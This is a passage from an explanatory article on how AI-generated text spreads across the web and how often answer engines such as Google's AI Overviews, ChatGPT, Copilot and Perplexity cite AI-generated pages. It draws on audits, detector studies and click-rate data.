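Similar changes have occurred in other languages. For *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, complete up to 100,000 news sentences per language from their first halves. Juzek then compared the model's endings with the originals to find the words it overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with that meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

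Juzek then checked how often the 20 most overused words in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight. On average, their frequency rose 15.1%, while that of a comparison set of words that the model did not overuse fell 4.5%. The overused words' frequency rose 71% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell 33% in Persian. The mix of news sites in the collection changed over time, and Juzek could not correct for this, so the average is more trustworthy than the figure for any one language.

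### Are human writers changing too?

These words could have spread because models wrote some of the news, because journalists used AI to edit their drafts, or because people picked up the words from reading AI-generated text. The increase is small enough that the first two explanations could account for it. If AI-written sentences used the words 30 times as often as human-written ones, replacing 0.5% of the text with AI-written sentences would raise the words' frequency by about 15%.

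Unscripted speech is better evidence of a change in people, because nobody uses a chatbot to edit it. Juzek cites two studies that found a shift toward AI-preferred words in unscripted spoken English. Some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT, so models may be speeding up existing trends. People may be starting to write more like language models, but the news data can't show how much of the change comes from people's own writing.

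Researchers measure detectors' false positives on text from before 2022, when nobody had been reading chatbot prose. If people now imitate that prose, detectors will mistake more human pages for AI-generated ones, and estimates of prevalence will rise even if people wrote all the additional flagged pages themselves.

### What caused the growth?

None of these surveys shows that answer engines caused the growth in AI-generated text. The AI share of new articles had reached 36% by late 2023, about six months before Google launched AI Overviews across the United States. Graphite suggests that companies have a simpler motive, to avoid paying a person hundreds of dollars for each article.

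The faster growth since January 2025 coincides with the spread of AI Overviews to more countries, but models also became better and cheaper in those months. English-language pages have gained AI-generated text faster than others, and many English speakers got AI Overviews early. English was already slightly ahead in February 2023, though, when chatbots worked best in English.

Graphite suggests that the AI-generated share of new articles levelled off because publishers learned that such articles do poorly in search. If so, a lack of readers is limiting how many of them get published, which is one way the feedback loop could weaken itself. Graphite did not test this explanation, and publishers may have had other reasons to keep using human writers.

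A rising AI share also doesn't mean people are writing less. Suppose people publish 100 travel guides a month and another 100 are AI-generated. The AI share is 50%, and would still be 50% if both numbers fell to 50. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using Common Crawl, because the size of each archive depends on how many pages its crawler collects. They would have to follow a fixed set of sites written by people, such as the island author's, and record when the owners stopped updating them.

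## Audits of what answer engines cite

An AI-generated page can only affect an answer if an engine retrieves it, so how common AI-generated text is on the web doesn't show how much of it gets into answers. Researchers measure that with audits, in which they submit a fixed list of queries to an engine, save the answers, download the cited pages, and classify each page by type of website or with an AI detector.

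Audits miss some sources. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), an audit of medical questions, 327 of 3,481 AI Overviews cited no source. Some citations lead to videos or dead links that a text detector can't classify. An engine may also read pages that it doesn't cite, so *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cautions against treating the displayed citations as a full record of what the engine retrieved.

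The results also depend on the queries and the date. In *Synthetic Sources?*, ChatGPT cited an average of 14.7 sources per question and Perplexity 7.9. In *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026), Perplexity cited more, with 16.4 to ChatGPT's 6.9.

### AI-generated pages among the sources

The broadest audit of AI-generated sources is *Synthetic Sources?*, by Allaham and Diakopoulos. They asked four engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the ordinary web interfaces. The politics and health questions came from people who had used AI search in the spring of 2025, and the environment questions from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

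The answers cited 26,266 different pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract text from 19,154 of them, and the detector Pangram classified 3,056 of those, or 16%, as AI-generated. The engines differed widely:

| Engine | Pages cited | Share classified as AI-generated | Concentration of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 6,007 | 27.8% | 0.49 |
| Gemini | 5,168 | 14.7% | 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 5,636 | 9.4% | 0.56 |
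| ChatGPT | 10,453 | 7.3% | 0.65 |

The engine shares aren't directly comparable with the 16%, because Allaham and Diakopoulos describe them as shares of everything an engine cited, including pages whose text they couldn't extract. On that basis, the overall figure would be about 12%. The paper's page counts give slightly different shares for three of the engines, but the engines' ranking stays the same.

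Pangram probably missed some AI-generated pages. It made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them human-written. But when the researchers tried it on 105 articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated, it classified 31% as human-written. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-generated pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23% instead of 16%. That estimate may be too high, because people could have written some of the 105 articles.

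The last column of the table is a Gini index, which is 0 if an engine cites every site equally often and close to 1 if nearly all its citations go to a few sites. Across all four engines, the 25 most-cited sites received 24% of the citations but supplied only 3% of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from the long tail, where most sites appeared only once. The island author's guide would be in the long tail too, so an engine that avoided AI-generated text by citing only famous sites would also stop citing it.

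Factually.co was one of the larger suppliers of AI-generated pages, with 28. The site calls itself an "AI-powered research tool", so one AI system was citing another's output. The audit didn't check whether such pages were accurate.

*10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*, a study by the detector company Originality.ai, used 29,000 queries about health, money, law and politics. Excluding the citations that the company's detector couldn't classify raises the share to about 12%. Both figures are lower than Copilot's 27.8%, but the difference could come from the engines, the queries or the detectors.

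### The leading place of Wikipedia

*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared engines on 11,000 real Google queries. Wikipedia was the most-cited site on every engine, appearing for 81% of queries in Google's ordinary results, 49% in a version of GPT-4o mini with web search, and 28% in AI Overviews.

These percentages may understate how much AI Overviews rely on Wikipedia. Only 57.8% of the queries produced an overview, so if the 28% counts all queries, Wikipedia appeared in about half of the overviews. Ordinary results also have more chances to include Wikipedia, because they list nine or ten links per query. GPT with search reached 49% even though it typically cited only three sources.

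However, the queries favored Wikipedia because they came from Natural Questions, a collection Google built from searches with a Wikipedia page among the top five results. Wikipedia was also the most-cited site in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, but it received less than 4% of all citations.

Engines differ more in their use of social media and forums, which supplied 8.5% of citations in AI Overviews and 0.1% in GPT with search. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, found a similar contrast in answers about large American companies. Video and community sites typically supplied 21% of citations in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, compared with 0.6% to 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Pagadala's figures come from a single marketing company's index.

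A citation doesn't show how much of the answer came from the page. Huang and colleagues split the answers into individual facts and used a program to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia pages scored 5.4 percentage points above the average for the sources cited with them, while social media and forum pages scored 22.1 points below it. Google's list of sources can therefore look more varied than the material that supports the answer.

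Part of this pattern may come from judging each page by its best-matching passage. Long pages, including many Wikipedia articles, have more passages that could match. When the researchers averaged over passages instead, the disadvantage of short pages in AI Overviews shrank from 21.7 points to 1.1.

### Do engines over-select AI-generated text?

Some rankers over-select AI-generated text in laboratory tests. To find out whether answer engines do too, an audit has to compare the pages they cite with the other pages available for the same query. The average share of AI-generated text across the whole web is the wrong baseline, because the pages that address a health question, for example, are not a random sample of the web.

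Whether answer engines appear to favor AI-generated pages can depend on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose 16% of cited pages are AI-generated. If 10% of the available pages were AI-generated, each would be about 1.7 times as likely to be cited as a human-written page. If the share were 24%, Visokay and colleagues' estimate for the whole web, each would be 0.6 times as likely.

Ong (2025), who works for Ahrefs, reports in *AI Overviews Cite AI-Generated Content More Than Human Writing* that 91% of the pages cited in AI Overviews contained at least some AI-generated text, compared with 74% of new pages across the web. Ong suggested that Google might favor such text. But the same article gives a figure of 86.5% for top-ranking pages, which are a more suitable baseline and reduce the gap from 17 points to 4.5. Most of these pages mixed human and AI-generated text, and some were as little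 as 1% AI-generated according to the detector.

Several audits do compare cited sources with search results for the same query, but on other features. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible than those on the first page of results. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that government sites made up 6% of the sources in overviews and 2% of ordinary results. *Do AI Assistants Cite Original Content?* (2026), a small test by the company On-Page.ai, scored 312 first-page results for how much each added beyond the pages ranking beside it. The scores of cited and uncited pages didn't differ measurably, which is discouraging for authors who hope first-hand reporting will earn citations.

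*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared how often AI Overviews cite AI-generated and human-written pages when answering "Your Money or Your Life" queries. This is Google's term for subjects such as health and finance, where bad information can do serious harm. AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often, even after the researchers controlled for the pages' rank in the search results.

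Audits need to control for search rank because it strongly affects citation. According to Originality.ai's *52% of AI Overview Citations Appear in the Top-10 Google Search Results*, pages in the top ten had a 38% chance of being cited, which implies about 18% for the next ten. If all the human-written pages were in the top ten and all the AI-generated ones were in the next ten, the human-written pages would be cited about twice as often even if authorship had no effect on citation.

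Kakimov and colleagues found the largest difference among highly ranked pages, but they attribute the difference mainly to citations of pages that weren't in the search results. The finding is harder to interpret because a page outside the results has no rank to control for, and the researchers can't see which uncited pages it was chosen over.

In Originality.ai's data, 52% of the citations in AI Overviews went to pages outside the top 100 results. Of these citations, 12.8% were to AI-generated pages, compared with 7.7% of citations to pages in the top 100. Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overview Citations From Top-Ranking Pages Drop Sharply* suggests that query fan-out, in which Google runs extra queries related to the original one, may explain why lower-ranking pages are cited. A page can answer one of these extra queries without ranking for the original. If few people have written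 about the extra query's narrower subject, Google may cite an AI-generated page for lack of alternatives.

Kakimov and colleagues' result is therefore moderate evidence that AI Overviews over-select AI-generated pages on these sensitive subjects. It doesn't show that Google's system responds to AI authorship itself, since AI-generated pages might answer the question more directly or fit the query better. Controlling for rank also hides any advantage these pages already had in the ranking. Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity didn't compare cited pages with uncited ones, so Copilot's high share could reflect either how it selects pages or which pages were available to it.

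A better audit would approximate the missing pool of candidate pages. Researchers could write plausible fan-out queries for each question, collect the search results for all of them, and run the same detector on cited and uncited pages. They would still be guessing at Google's queries, but they could test whether different guesses changed the audit's result.

### What a citation is worth

A citation brings an author few visits. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, the paper behind Pew's figures, followed 900 American adults in March 2025. The participants clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. If each overview cited three pages and they shared the clicks equally, a thousand views of overviews that cite the island guide would bring its author about three visits.

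Pew's researchers could identify clicks on only the first three cited links, so they may have missed some. But if a page appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, they credited the click to the overview.

The newer randomized trial by Agarwal and Sen suggests a somewhat higher rate than Pew's. If links inside the overviews supplied about 8% of the 0.38 organic clicks per search, all the cited pages together received roughly three clicks per 100 searches. But the trial's click rates were higher than Pew's for ordinary results too, so the difference doesn't show that people have started using citations more.

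Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* reports figures from the marketing agency Seer Interactive for how often people click on a page when it appears in search:

| Situation | Click rate |
|---|---|
| No AI Overview | 3.3% |
| AI Overview that cites the page | 2.1% |
| AI Overview that doesn't cite the page | 0.9% |

A citation probably recovers less than the table suggests, which is half of the clicks that the overview removes. Cited pages tend to rank higher, and higher-ranked pages get more clicks anyway. The searches without an overview are also different from the searches with one.

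People follow references in chatbots more often, at least when researchers are observing them. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates, with people hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Hovering may be enough to check a claim, but it doesn't take the reader to the author's page. Participants were mostly satisfied with the answers, including those from systems with less accurate references.

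Some publishers can benefit from a citation even if nobody visits the cited page. A software company, for example, may gain a customer when an answer recommends its product. But the island author's advertisements earn nothing until somebody visits. Many cited publishers are in a similar position, since *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that overviews cited.
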